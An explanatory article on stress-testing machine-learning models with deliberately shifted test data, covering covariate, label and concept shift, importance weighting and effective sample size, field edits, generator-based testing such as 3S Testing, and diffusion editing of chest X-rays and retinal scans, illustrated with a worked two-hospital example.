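# Stress-testing models with edited data, injected missing values and extreme values

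## What does a deliberately shifted test set measure that a held-out test set does not?

In machine learning, stress-testing means scoring a trained model on data that deliberately differ from its training data. Developers more commonly set aside a random part of their records as a held-out test set, fit the model to the rest, and report how often it errs on the held-out part. Because the split is random, the held-out records resemble the training records. This makes them useful for checking whether the model has merely memorised its training data, but less useful for judging how it will perform at another hospital, in a later year or with a different camera.

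Evaluators study those other conditions using either a specified shift or an inferred shift. In a specified shift, they choose a change and apply it to the data themselves, so they know it completely. In an inferred shift, the change has already happened in the world, and they must estimate it from partial evidence such as unlabelled records or published summary figures. The same few definitions apply to both.

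### Two distributions, two expected losses

A record consists of inputs x, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a label y, which the model has to predict. The source distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each possible record in the data that developers use to train the model and ordinarily to test it. The target distribution q(x, y) gives the probability of each record in the setting where people use the model or may use it. A stress-test distribution is one that an evaluator deliberately shifts away from the source, often to stand in for a target that nobody has observed yet.

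A loss function ℓ scores each prediction. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss is simply the error rate. A fixed model f then has two expected losses, with each sum running over all possible records:

L(p) = Σ p(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

L(q) = Σ q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The two lines differ only in the frequencies. A model can therefore perform worse even though it has not changed and makes no new kinds of mistakes.

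The average loss on a random held-out set estimates L(p). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this kind of validation as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover any other distribution, even if the held-out set is larger. More held-out data only narrows the margin of error around L(p), which may be the wrong quantity to estimate.

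### A hospital with 1,000 patients

In an invented example, a model predicts from hospital patients' records whether they have a certain disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 80 of the sick and 180 of the 900 healthy, and any result goes into the patient's record. The model errs on 10% of the sick patients who were tested, 60% of the sick who were not, 20% of the healthy who were tested and 5% of the healthy who were not. That makes 8 + 12 + 36 + 36 = 92 errors, or 9.2% overall. The error rate among the sick is 20%.

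A random held-out set of 1,000 patients from this hospital would give a figure near 9.2%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or about 0.1 with 100,000 patients. If a second hospital has the same proportion of sick patients, but its doctors order the test for only 40 of every 100 sick patients, the model will do worse there. Adding more held-out records from the first hospital would not reveal this, because their plain average would stay near 9.2%.

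### What can change

Any distribution over records factors in two ways, where the vertical bar reads "given":

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The standard names for shifts depend on which distribution changes. In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the relation of label to inputs, p(y | x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, an epidemic might double the number of sick patients without changing how they present. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) argues that this assumption often suits medicine, because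 clinical behaviour given a diagnosis can stay the same across populations.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same inputs now go with different labels. Some authors use the term only when the input frequencies stay the same, but p(x) and p(y | x) often change together, and the looser usage is more practical.

The change at the second hospital is mainly a concept shift, though it is easily mistaken for a covariate shift because doctors there merely order fewer tests. With "test ordered" as the input, 80 of the 260 tested patients (31%) are sick at the first hospital, compared with 40 of 220 (18%) at the second. Among untested patients, the share who are sick rises from 2.7% to 7.7%. The relation between label and input has therefore changed, and the drop in testing adds a small covariate shift. The overall share of sick patients is the same at both hospitals.

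For anyone building a test, a more important distinction is whether new kinds of record appear. In a subpopulation shift, existing kinds of record become more or less common, but no new kinds appear. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the source and target as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. The second hospital fits this description because the contents of its four groups (sick or healthy, tested or untested) stay the same. The paper also counts cases where an attribute is completely absent from training but appears in use. Those cases fall outside the narrower definition given here, and the arithmetic for them is quite different, as shown below.

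Corruption is a change to the recorded values, and it can create records that the source never contained. The software library *Jenga* generates missing values, outliers, typos and noisy measurements. Hodge and colleagues' list of causes of covariate shift includes a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. That classification seems to understate the change. A reading of 20 used to mean frost and now means a mild day, so the relation between the label and the recorded value has changed as well.

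### Importance weighting

For a subpopulation shift an evaluator need not collect a single new record. Multiply and divide each term of L(q) by p(x, y), and the target loss becomes a weighted source loss:

L(q) = Σ p(x, y) · w(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y), where w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y)

This is importance weighting, which weights each source record by how common its kind is in the target relative to the source. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces its use against covariate shift to work by Shimodaira in 2000. At the second hospital, sick tested patients are half as common as at the first (40 against 80), so their records get weight 0.5. Sick untested patients are three times as common (60 against 20), so their records get weight 3. Healthy patients' records keep weight 1.

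| Group | Patients, first hospital | Error rate | Errors | Weight | Patients, second hospital | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 80 | 10% | 8 | 0.5 | 40 | 4 |
| Sick, untested | 20 | 60% | 12 | 3 | 60 | 36 |
| Healthy, tested | 180 | 20% | 36 | 1 | 180 | 36 |
| Healthy, untested | 720 | 5% | 36 | 1 | 720 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | | 92 (9.2%) | | 1,000 | 112 (11.2%) |

Overall error rises from 9.2% to 11.2%, which a reader might overlook, but error among the sick doubles from 20% to 40%. The overall rise is small because the healthy make up nine tenths of the average and their error is unchanged.

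The weights simplify when only one set of frequencies changes. If only the input frequencies change, p(y | x) cancels and the weight is q(x) / p(x). If only the label frequencies change, the weight depends on the label alone, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes (target shift is another name for label shift). For example, if an epidemic raises the number of sick patients from 100 to 200 in 1,000, each sick record gets weight 2, each healthy record gets weight 8/9, and the overall error rate is 10.4%. The error rate among the sick stays at 20%, because they present as they did before. Two shifts can therefore have fairly similar overall error rates but very different error rates among the sick.

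The method needs more data and further assumptions. Only 20 of the original records describe sick untested patients, and after weighting they account for 36 of the 112 errors. One more error among those 20 would have moved the estimate by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* warns of this instability in finite samples and lists the severity of the shift and the accuracy of the estimated weights among the factors that determine how much correction is wise.

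The assumption is that the makeup of each group does not change. The 60 sick patients who go untested at the second hospital must resemble the 20 who went untested at the first. That is doubtful if the first hospital's doctors skipped the test only for patients who looked well, so the reason values are missing matters as well as how many are missing. The evaluator also needs target frequencies, and can assume them, search the plausible ones for the highest loss (the worst-case risk), or estimate them from unlabeled target records.

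### Where weighting stops

The weight has p(x, y) in its denominator, so no finite weight can account for a target record that the source never produces. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) states formally that the source must assign positive probability wherever the target does.

Outside that range, even the definition of concept shift can fail. Earlier theory bounds a model's target error by its source error plus one term for covariate shift and one for concept shift, which it defines as the average difference between source and target labelling. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this average has no determinate value when the target has inputs that the source lacks, because the source has no labels for those inputs and any value could be assigned to them. They instead match source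 inputs with nearby target inputs and compare labels within each matched pair. The matching minimises total distance plus a penalty term that makes it unique. The result is well defined, but it depends on what the analyst counts as near.

A tester can also shift the data directly by taking a labelled source record, altering its inputs, keeping the label and running the model on the result. D'Amour and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as one formed by drawing (x, y) from the training distribution and replacing x with T(x), where T is the chosen transformation, such as adding noise to a photograph. Reweighting correct records cannot show how a model handles laboratory results recorded in the wrong unit, but a tester can find out in minutes by converting the values by hand. Keeping the label is safe only if the alteration leaves the truth about the case unchanged. Recording a result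 in the wrong unit does not change whether the patient is ill, but enough noise can make a photograph unrecognisable to anyone.

### Models that a held-out set cannot tell apart

Besides predicting one model's error elsewhere, a shifted test set can distinguish between models that look identical on the held-out set. For example, another model might err on 20% of the sick whether or not they had the test, and err on the healthy at the same rates as the hospital's original model. At the first hospital it would make 16 + 4 + 36 + 36 = 92 errors, matching the original model's error rates of 9.2% overall and 20% among the sick. At the second hospital it would still make 92 errors, while the original model would make 112.

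D'Amour and colleagues argue that this situation is common. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance, and they looked for underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed that fixes a model's starting point, and scored the resulting models on stress tests. In every application, they found evidence that models with equal held-out performance performed differently on the stress tests. If the shift had only made the task harder, all the models' scores would have fallen by about the same amount.

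They used three kinds of stress test. A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by some feature and scores each part, which would reveal the 60% error among sick untested patients. A shifted evaluation draws the test data from a new distribution and gives an average, like the 11.2%. A contrastive evaluation changes a single record, for example by deleting the laboratory result from one patient's file, then runs the model again to see whether the prediction changes in a way that it should not. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) still uses this scheme to introduce stress tests in a study of prostate cancer models.

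### Corner cases and averages

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that an average score on a better-chosen distribution still gives every record, context and type of error the same weight. A system that is right 99% of the time may hide a severe fault in the remaining 1%. If a self-driving car misclassifies a pedestrian, that counts as one error, the same as misclassifying a can on the street. A score for a stop-sign detector ignores whether there were cyclists in the picture. Software engineers, by contrast, write tests for particular conditions that they expect to cause trouble, and each test passes or fails on its own. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want learned models to be tested this way too, on corner cases specific to the task, ranked by how bad a failure would be where the system will run.

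A failure of unknown frequency is hard to act on, because repairing it usually makes the model worse on other cases. Suppose each hospital can make its model raise the alarm more readily for untested patients. The model then misses half as many of the sick ones, but raises false alarms for 10% of the healthy ones instead of 5%. The first hospital finds 6 more sick patients for 36 more false alarms, and the second finds 18 more for the same 36. Six false alarms per patient found may be too many, while two may be acceptable. The corner case is the same at both hospitals, so a tester who reports it without its frequency has not given either one enough information to decide whether to make the change.

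The reply is right about the order of repairs, but it is a poor reason not to look for failures, since nobody can estimate the frequency of a failure that nobody has found. If the harm is grave and the repair is easy, a rough upper limit on the frequency is enough to decide whether to act. A case that never appears in 1,000 random records could still, at 95% confidence, have a frequency of about 3 in 1,000. The tester does need to decide which cases count. Hodge and colleagues count those that fall within the conditions for which the developers claim safety. For a car meant for European roads, this includes a rare European traffic sign but not a Chinese one, though the training data may contain few examples of either.

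### The rule that lets a record in

To select unusual cases, testers must first define what makes a case unusual. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, noticed that many existing stress tests define this in the same form, and they organise the field by it. Testers choose some auxiliary information C about each record and a function φ that turns C into 1 or 0. They keep only the records with φ = 1 in the test set and can choose to train only on those with φ = 0. In a wildlife benchmark, C is the identity of the camera, and φ = 1 for cameras outside the training list. In a satellite-image benchmark, C is the date, and φ = 1 for images from 2013 onwards. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, φ = 1 for birds on the wrong background.

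A rule of this kind is the crudest form of importance weighting, giving zero weight to the records it excludes and equal weight to the rest. The choice of rule can determine the result. At the first hospital, the error rate is 9.2% overall, 6.5% when the rule selects all untested patients, and 60% when it selects only untested patients who are sick.

Madras and Zemel show a milder version of this on real photographs. Their suite, NOOCh ("naturally-occurring out-of-context challenge sets"), covers 12 tasks of the form "is there a cow in this picture?" They built two test sets for each task, using a different rule to select the hard cases. The first rule is based on companion objects that usually appear with the cow and take up more of the picture, such as grass, so a cow without grass is a hard case, and so is grass without a cow. The second compares the picture's captions with the typical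 captions of cow pictures. The rules classify some images differently. Cows on a pavement are hard only by the companion rule, while a giraffe with some cows in the grass behind it is hard only by the caption rule. They matched the number of hard cases under the two rules so that size would not explain any difference.

Madras and Zemel then compared ordinary training with other methods, including one that minimises the loss of the worst-off group in the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On the hard cases in Waterbirds, the worst-group method scored 0.929 and ordinary training 0.691. The averages were 0.911 and 0.865 under the companion rule, and 0.849 and 0.826 under the caption rule. The groups given to the method in training match the Waterbirds rule exactly, the companion rule roughly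 and the caption rule hardly at all, and the method's advantage shrinks in that order. Testing on Waterbirds alone would have greatly overstated how well the method works. Madras and Zemel add that some unusual cases will fit no computable rule, so people still have to look for them.

Some of this testing will soon be relevant to a legal duty in the European Union. Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* refers to consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance summary, lists reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions among the evidence a provider can show. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI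 in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices.

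## How is a known test set edited to produce a chosen shift?

To produce a chosen shift in labelled test data, an evaluator can change the proportions of existing records, edit fields in individual records, or use a generative model, which learns from examples to produce similar ones. Changing the proportions adds no invented data, so it can mislead only if the proportions are poorly chosen or based on too few records. A generative model can supply cases that the source lacks, but someone has to check that they are the cases the evaluator asked for.

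### Resampling and reweighting

Reweighting keeps every record and multiplies its loss by a weight, as in the hospital example. Resampling reaches the same proportions by drawing records. The evaluator can draw with replacement, giving each record a chance proportional to its weight, or use rejection sampling, which goes through the records once and keeps each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. At the second hospital the largest weight is 3, so rejection sampling keeps all 20 of the sick untested patients, about 13 of the 80 sick tested ones and about 300 of the 900 healthy ones. This gives the right proportions but discards about two thirds of the data.

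Drawing with replacement has a less visible cost. A resampled set of 1,000 patients contains about 60 sick untested ones, but they are all copies of the same 20 people, and a third copy of a patient reveals nothing about the model that the first did not. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights over the sum of the squared weights:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

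If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of records. For the second hospital, the weights sum to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 + 900 × 1 = 1,000 and their squares to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9 + 900 × 1 = 1,100, so n_eff is about 909. The weighted estimate of 11.2% is therefore roughly as precise as a plain average over 909 patients from the second hospital itself, a small loss of precision from the 1,000 records used.

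Suppose a third hospital tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. The 20 sick untested and 180 healthy tested patients get weight 5, and the other 800 get weight 0. The weights still sum to 1,000, but their squares sum to 200 × 25 = 5,000, so n_eff falls to 200. The estimated error rate is 24% overall and 60% among the sick. The estimate for the sick is based on 20 people, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points.

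The n_eff can also be adequate for the whole set but small for one group. Under the milder shift, n_eff among the sick alone is 100² / 200 = 50, and the standard error of their 40% error rate is about 7 points. Computing n_eff separately for each group whose error rate the evaluator plans to report helps catch this problem. Even then, n_eff is only a guide to precision, because the formula includes the weights but not how the model's errors are distributed.

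Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that models tend to perform least consistently on small groups, where test sets also measure performance least precisely. Evaluators therefore have the least reliable estimates for the groups they have most reason to worry about.

Resampling a test set to shift its labels takes about the least effort of any stress test, but some researchers leave it out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, surveyed 26 papers on how to choose which test inputs to label. Eight used corrupted data, 11 used inputs altered on purpose to cause errors, two used natural shifts, and none used a label shift.

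Weighting also cannot supply a kind of record that the source lacks. If the first hospital admits no children, resampling will not show how its model handles them. Having only a few such records helps little, because their weights can become very large while n_eff stays at only a few. To get past these limits, the evaluator has to create records.

### Changing fields in a record

Suppose the first hospital is about to replace its laboratory analyser with one that reads 10% higher, and an evaluator wants to know how this will affect the model. The evaluator multiplies each laboratory result in the test set by 1.1. For a healthy man of 58, this raises the result from 46 to 50.6, which is above the upper limit of normal of 50.

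After editing the result, the evaluator recomputes the fields that depend on it. These are the flag for high results and perhaps a risk score that the hospital's software calculates from the result. Otherwise, the record would show a result above the limit flagged as normal, which neither analyser would produce, and the model's prediction might change because of that contradiction rather than because of the new analyser.

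The evaluator next checks whether the man's label should change. It stays "healthy" because his doctors ruled out the disease by biopsy, and his blood is the same whichever machine tests it. If the hospital had taken its labels from the flag instead, the new machine would also change the recorded diagnosis, and the evaluator would have to decide whether the model is supposed to predict the disease or the diagnosis.

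In a second edit, the evaluator wants an older population and changes a healthy woman's age from 40 to 75. Her date of birth, age group and risk score have to change too. But the label "healthy" describes her at 40, and nobody knows whether she would be healthy at 75. Across a whole test set, such labels make the disease too rare. If 5% of patients have the disease at 40 and 25% have it at 75, then changing the ages of 1,000 forty-year-olds to 75 produces a group with 50 sick patients, while a real group of 75-year-olds would have 250. A model that correctly treats age as a risk factor will flag many of the other 950 patients, and the test will count those flags as mistakes.

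Last, an expert should read a random sample of the edited records and check whether each label is still correct. Finding 2 bad edits in 100 gives an upper limit of about 6.2% on the share of bad edits, at 95% confidence. If 6% of the edits are bad and there are only two labels, a perfect model would appear to err on 6% of the records, because each bad edit leaves the wrong label in place. A model with a true error rate of 10% on both sound and bad edits would appear to err on 0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 90% = 14.8%.

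Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, builds this kind of audit into a bound on the model's error. The setting is one where a program proposes edits, an automatic validator accepts or rejects them, and a person audits a random sample of those accepted. Leaving aside margins for sampling error, the bound is

error on validly edited data ≤ error on unedited data + c / (1 − d)

where c is the share of accepted edits that change the model's prediction, and d is the upper limit on the share of accepted edits that are bad. The division allows for the possibility that every changed prediction occurred on a valid edit. With 9.2% error on unedited data, predictions changing on 4% of accepted edits and d at 6.2%, the bound is 9.2% + 4.3% = 13.5%.

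The bound holds only if the validator's decisions are independent of the record's content, which is a strong assumption. If the validator tends to reject valid edits that would have caused the model to make an error, the accepted edits will make the model look better than it is. The bound covers mixtures of single edits but not two edits applied to the same record, so separate tests of the new analyser and of older patients would not cover older patients measured on the new analyser.

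### Letting a generator complete the record

In the second edit, the age moved and the label could not follow. Van Breugel and colleagues' method, 3S Testing, avoids this by having a generative model fill in everything that the evaluator has not fixed, including the label. A patient given the age of 75 then gets a diagnosis drawn from those that 75-year-olds have. Writing c for the columns whose frequencies the evaluator changes and r for all the others, the shifted distribution is

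p_s(c, r) = p_s(c) · p(r | c)

where s is the size of the shift. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a generative model to the source test set so that, given values for c, it produces plausible values for r. Van Breugel and colleagues used CTGAN, a neural network designed for tables.
2. Choose the shifted distribution p_s(c). For a number such as age, they slide the whole distribution along by s, so that p_s(c) = p_0(c − s), where p_0 is the original distribution. For a yes-or-no column they move the log-odds: ln[p_s / (1 − p_s)] = ln[p_0 / (1 − p_0)] − s. With 10% of patients sick, s = −1 raises the share to about 23%.
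3. Draw values of c from this distribution and let the generator fill in r.
4. Score the model on the resulting records.
5. Repeat with other values of s, to see how performance changes with the size of the shift.

Step 2 can also use real information about the target, such as the published mean and spread of patients' ages, or a list of individual patients' ages and sexes.

The method assumes that p(r | c) stays the same. If c is the label, this is label shift, and if c is all of the inputs, it is covariate shift. The choice of c can determine whether the estimated error rate rises or falls. The second hospital tests 22% of its patients, compared with 26% at the first. An evaluator who knew only this might shift the "tested" column and let the generator fill in the others. Even with a perfect generator, 31% of tested patients and 2.7% of untested patients would still be sick, as at the first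 hospital, and the estimated error rate would be 8.8%. That is lower than the original 9.2%, but the true rate at the second hospital is 11.2%. Shifting "tested" and "sick" together would give the right estimate, but the evaluator would have to know that the two had changed together.

Van Breugel and colleagues compared their estimates with measured performance on large held-out sets of real records. For groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, the average error was 11.90 with generated data and 20.29 with the real test set. When they shifted one feature at a time in Adult, a dataset often used in this research, the average error in estimated accuracy was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for rejection sampling.

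In a harder test with a naturally occurring shift, Van Breugel and colleagues trained seven models on American cancer records. They then used 3S Testing to estimate each model's accuracy in Britain, taking the distributions of some features from British records. The estimates were off by 0.023 on average, or 2.3 percentage points, and ranked the seven models in the correct order. The average error was 0.258 with the unchanged American test set and 0.180 with rejection sampling. Three established methods that used all of the unlabelled British records did worse than rejection sampling, with errors between 0.201 and 0.249. The researchers think this is because those methods rely on the models' predicted probabilities, which suits neural networks better than the other kinds of model common for tabular data.

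The error of rejection sampling varied widely here, from 0.014 to 0.373 across the seven models, and for one model it was lower than the error of 3S Testing (0.028 against 0.051). Such variation would be expected when estimates are based on the few records that survive the sampling.

A generator trained on the test set adds no information, but it can improve on the test set by carrying patterns from well-populated parts of the table into sparse ones. If a laboratory value rises with age in the same way in every ethnic group, a few patients are enough to place a small group on the curve. If it rises differently in the small group, the generator will produce many synthetic patients with the wrong values.

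Cannon (2025), in *Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data*, compared the dependencies between columns in real and generated tables and found that CTGAN did not reproduce those of the real data. An accuracy estimate can still be right, because the model may not use the dependency that the generator misses. As a warning signal, Van Breugel and colleagues train 5 or 10 generators from different random starting points and report the average estimate plus or minus two standard deviations. These intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real test set and contained the true value more often. But generators of one design, fitted to the same rows, can share a fault, in which case their estimates agree but are all wrong. Another check, which takes little work, is to generate data with no shift and compare the model's score on them with its score on the real test set, since any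 gap comes from the generator.

### Editing chest X-rays

An X-ray has no columns to hold constant, so an evaluator needs another way to specify what should change and what should not. This matters when testing models that detect pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so in many datasets nearly everyone with a drain has a pneumothorax, and a model can score well by detecting drains. Exposing this requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. Such images made up 1% of the dataset used in *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), and the test set contained 16 of them.

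They made 628 more by taking X-rays of patients with both a drain and a pneumothorax and erasing the pneumothorax. They used a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a text prompt. The model was trained on other collections of chest X-rays, where drains and pneumothorax also tend to appear together, so a prompt to remove the disease was liable to remove the drain as well. Their editing method, RadEdit, prevents this with two masks.

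The method first adds noise to the X-ray in steps and stores the result of each step, so that it can retrace them. It then removes the noise, strongly following a prompt for a normal X-ray inside an edit mask drawn around the pneumothorax. It restores the stored original at every step inside a keep mask drawn around the drain. Everywhere else it removes the noise without a prompt, which lets the surrounding tissue adjust and avoids a visible seam at the edge of the edit mask. Afterwards, a separate model compares the change in the image with the change in its description, and Pérez-García and colleagues discard images for which the two agree too little (a cosine similarity below 0.2).

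They applied the method to three tasks, in each case comparing a model trained on narrow or biased data with one trained on better data. Results for the first two tasks are given as accuracy. Results for the third, outlining the lungs, are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Task | Edit | Biased model, real data | Biased model, edited data | Comparison model, real data | Comparison model, edited data |
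|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect COVID-19 | Signs of disease erased | 99.1% | 5.5% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Detect pneumothorax | Disease erased, drain kept | 93.3% | 17.9% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Outline the lungs | Fluid added | 97.4 | 93.8 | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| Outline the lungs | Pacemaker added | 97.4 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| Outline the lungs | Solid-looking patches added | 97.4 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 88.1 |

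The biased COVID-19 detector was trained on positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. It could distinguish the collections by features such as the left and right markers on the images, and it kept classifying the edited X-rays as positive because the markers were still there. The comparison detector was trained on positive and negative cases from the same collection, and its accuracy barely changed. This is a sensible control, because if clumsy editing had caused the biased detector's collapse, it should have hurt the comparison detector too.

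The drop from 99.1% to 5.5% reflects an edited set made up entirely of negative cases that carry the misleading clue. The detector raised a false alarm for 94.5% of them. This is an error rate for one group, like the 60% among the first hospital's sick untested patients. In the pneumothorax data, such cases are 1% of all images, so getting every one wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 1 point. On a ward where doctors take X-rays to see whether a drain has worked, every recovered patient who still has the drain in place is such a case.

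Whether the original label stays correct also depends on the edit. Adding a pacemaker inside the lung region does not change the outline of the lungs, so the old outline can still serve as the correct answer. Enlarging the heart would push the outline inwards, so Pérez-García and colleagues say that their method cannot yet test lung outlining on patients with enlarged hearts. An editor can also make the label wrong by moving parts of the image it was not asked to move. When the same researchers added fluid to the lungs with LANCE, an earlier method that uses a prompt and no masks, the comparison model's overlap with the original outlines fell to 78.9, compared with 93.9 after RadEdit. Much of that loss probably comes from lungs that had changed shape in the picture, and an evaluator relying on LANCE would have blamed the model.

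### Grading the size of a shift

Erasing a disease is all or nothing, but cameras, populations and habits usually change by degrees. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, constructed image datasets in which the strength of the shift is a dial. An image generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and neighbouring codes give similar pictures. Friedman and Chowers drew their training images from one region of the codes and their test images from another. They define the intensity of the shift as

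I = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |B|

where A is the set of images that the training distribution can produce, B is the set that the shifted distribution can produce, and the bars denote size. If A covers three quarters of B, the intensity is 0.25.

They shifted the codes in three ways: by rotating the region, by extending it outwards past its edge, and by training on codes close to the centre and testing on codes spread more widely. They did this for imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and of ten classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Accuracy fell steadily as the shifts grew stronger, even where a person could hardly see a difference between the images. Training on randomly altered copies of the images helped, but accuracy still dropped by around 10%. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference.

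This is a neat way to compare types of network, since everything except the intensity can stay fixed. It is less useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular model, because nobody can say which camera or city corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees between two regions of latent codes. The definition of intensity also ignores how often each kind of input occurs, as Friedman and Chowers acknowledge. The first and second hospitals have exactly the same kinds of patient, so the intensity of the shift between them is zero, although the model's error rate among the sick doubles.

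### Changes that nobody requested

A shift described in words is easier to interpret, provided that the generator changes only what the words describe. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for a photo of a plate in the grass. A classifier trained on ImageNet recognised the plate in 2% of the resulting images. This result alone does not show that the grass caused the errors, because Stable Diffusion may also have changed the plate.

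Most of the errors came from the plates being empty rather than from the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's plates were almost always empty, with or without grass. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates that matched ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it, but on matching empty plates it was 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's answers confirmed that the emptiness was the problem.

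To get matching plates, they used a technique called Textual Inversion. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they left the generator unchanged and searched for a new "word" that makes it reproduce that class's training images. This "word" is a list of numbers used in place of the numbers for a real word. They then used it in a prompt for a photo of the object in the grass. The new word for "plate" also captures the food and the usual angle and style, so nobody has to notice and describe them.

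An image generated to show a plate on grass can still lack the plate or the grass. Vendrow and colleagues therefore used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption, to score each image against two captions, one naming the object and one naming the shift. They discarded images that scored too low on either. They also asked crowd workers to pick out the images in a grid that had the right object or the right setting. The workers picked generated images more often than images from a web search, and even more often after the CLIP filter. The resulting benchmark covers 23 shifts, including snow and pencil sketches.

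The filter also introduces bias. Vendrow and colleagues set its threshold for the object at the 20th percentile of real ImageNet photographs, so a fifth of those photographs would fail. Only 7.4% of the images generated without any shift failed, which suggests that the generated plates and dogs are more typical than the real ones, and probably easier to recognise. About 40% of the images with the object in water failed, and some of those may have been valid but difficult. Discarding valid images because they are difficult is the content-dependent validation that Alavi's bound rules out, and it makes a model look more robust than it is.

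### Tests of whether edits are faithful

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure directly how often editors make the requested change. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) counts an edit as valid only if the editor returns a usable image, makes the requested change, makes no other change to the findings or devices, and leaves no visible artefacts. Afaq and Raza gave 240 requests to each of several editors, and two readers judged the results without knowing which editor had produced each image. RadEdit produced a valid edit in 82.1% of cases and an unrequested change in 7.1%, compared with 93.3% and 1.7% for Afaq and Raza's own editor. The gap between the two may not hold elsewhere, because Afaq and Raza ran RadEdit themselves and used images from a single hospital collection, but the failure rate is useful even without the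 comparison.

RadEdit made the requested change in 92.1% of the cases that the readers judged, which helps in interpreting the pneumothorax result. If it also failed 8% of the time in Pérez-García and colleagues' test, then 8% of their edited X-rays still showed a pneumothorax, and a perfect detector would have been marked wrong on those images. The comparison detector erred on 18% of the edited images, so bad edits could account for nearly half of its errors, though the filter should have removed some of them. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the gap to a mild remaining reliance on chest drains, which may be only part of the explanation. The biased detector erred on 82%, which is too many for any plausible rate of bad edits to explain.

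Afaq and Raza also point out that measuring preservation only outside the edited region is uninformative, because their editor pastes that region into the original image and leaves everything else identical. The score would be perfect even if the region included a pacemaker that should have been preserved. They instead marked the areas to protect independently of the region the editor chose.

Some unrequested changes are invisible to a reader who is looking for disease. In one example from *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), four existing editing methods added fluid to the lungs in a chest X-ray. Classifiers that predict race and age from the image gave a different race after three of the edits and a clearly different age after the fourth. If the model under test also picks up signs of age, its output may change because of those signs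 rather than the fluid.

Editing a retinal scan can make it look like another patient's. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) compared three methods for altering scans of people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. All three produced realistic images and were about equally good at making the requested change. Four clinically trained readers then judged whether pairs of scans showed the same eye. One method starts from a noisy copy of the original scan. When the researchers tuned it only for realism and successful edits, the readers judged its results to show a different eye more often than the same one. With the other two methods, the readers did about as well as on pairs of real scans. Stronger edits preserved less of the eye's identity under every method, but the settings could be chosen to take identity into account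 with little loss of realism or editing success.

If an edit produces a different eye with the right disease, the scan may still be a good test case for an average score over many scans. But it invalidates a contrastive evaluation, which depends on changing one thing about one patient.

Expert readers are expensive, so researchers also use automatic checks. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, accepts an edit only if enough has changed inside the target region and little has changed outside it. The check first aligns the two images, because an editor can move the whole scene slightly without changing its content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adds a control in which the editor runs with no edit requested, so any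 difference from the original must come from the editor.

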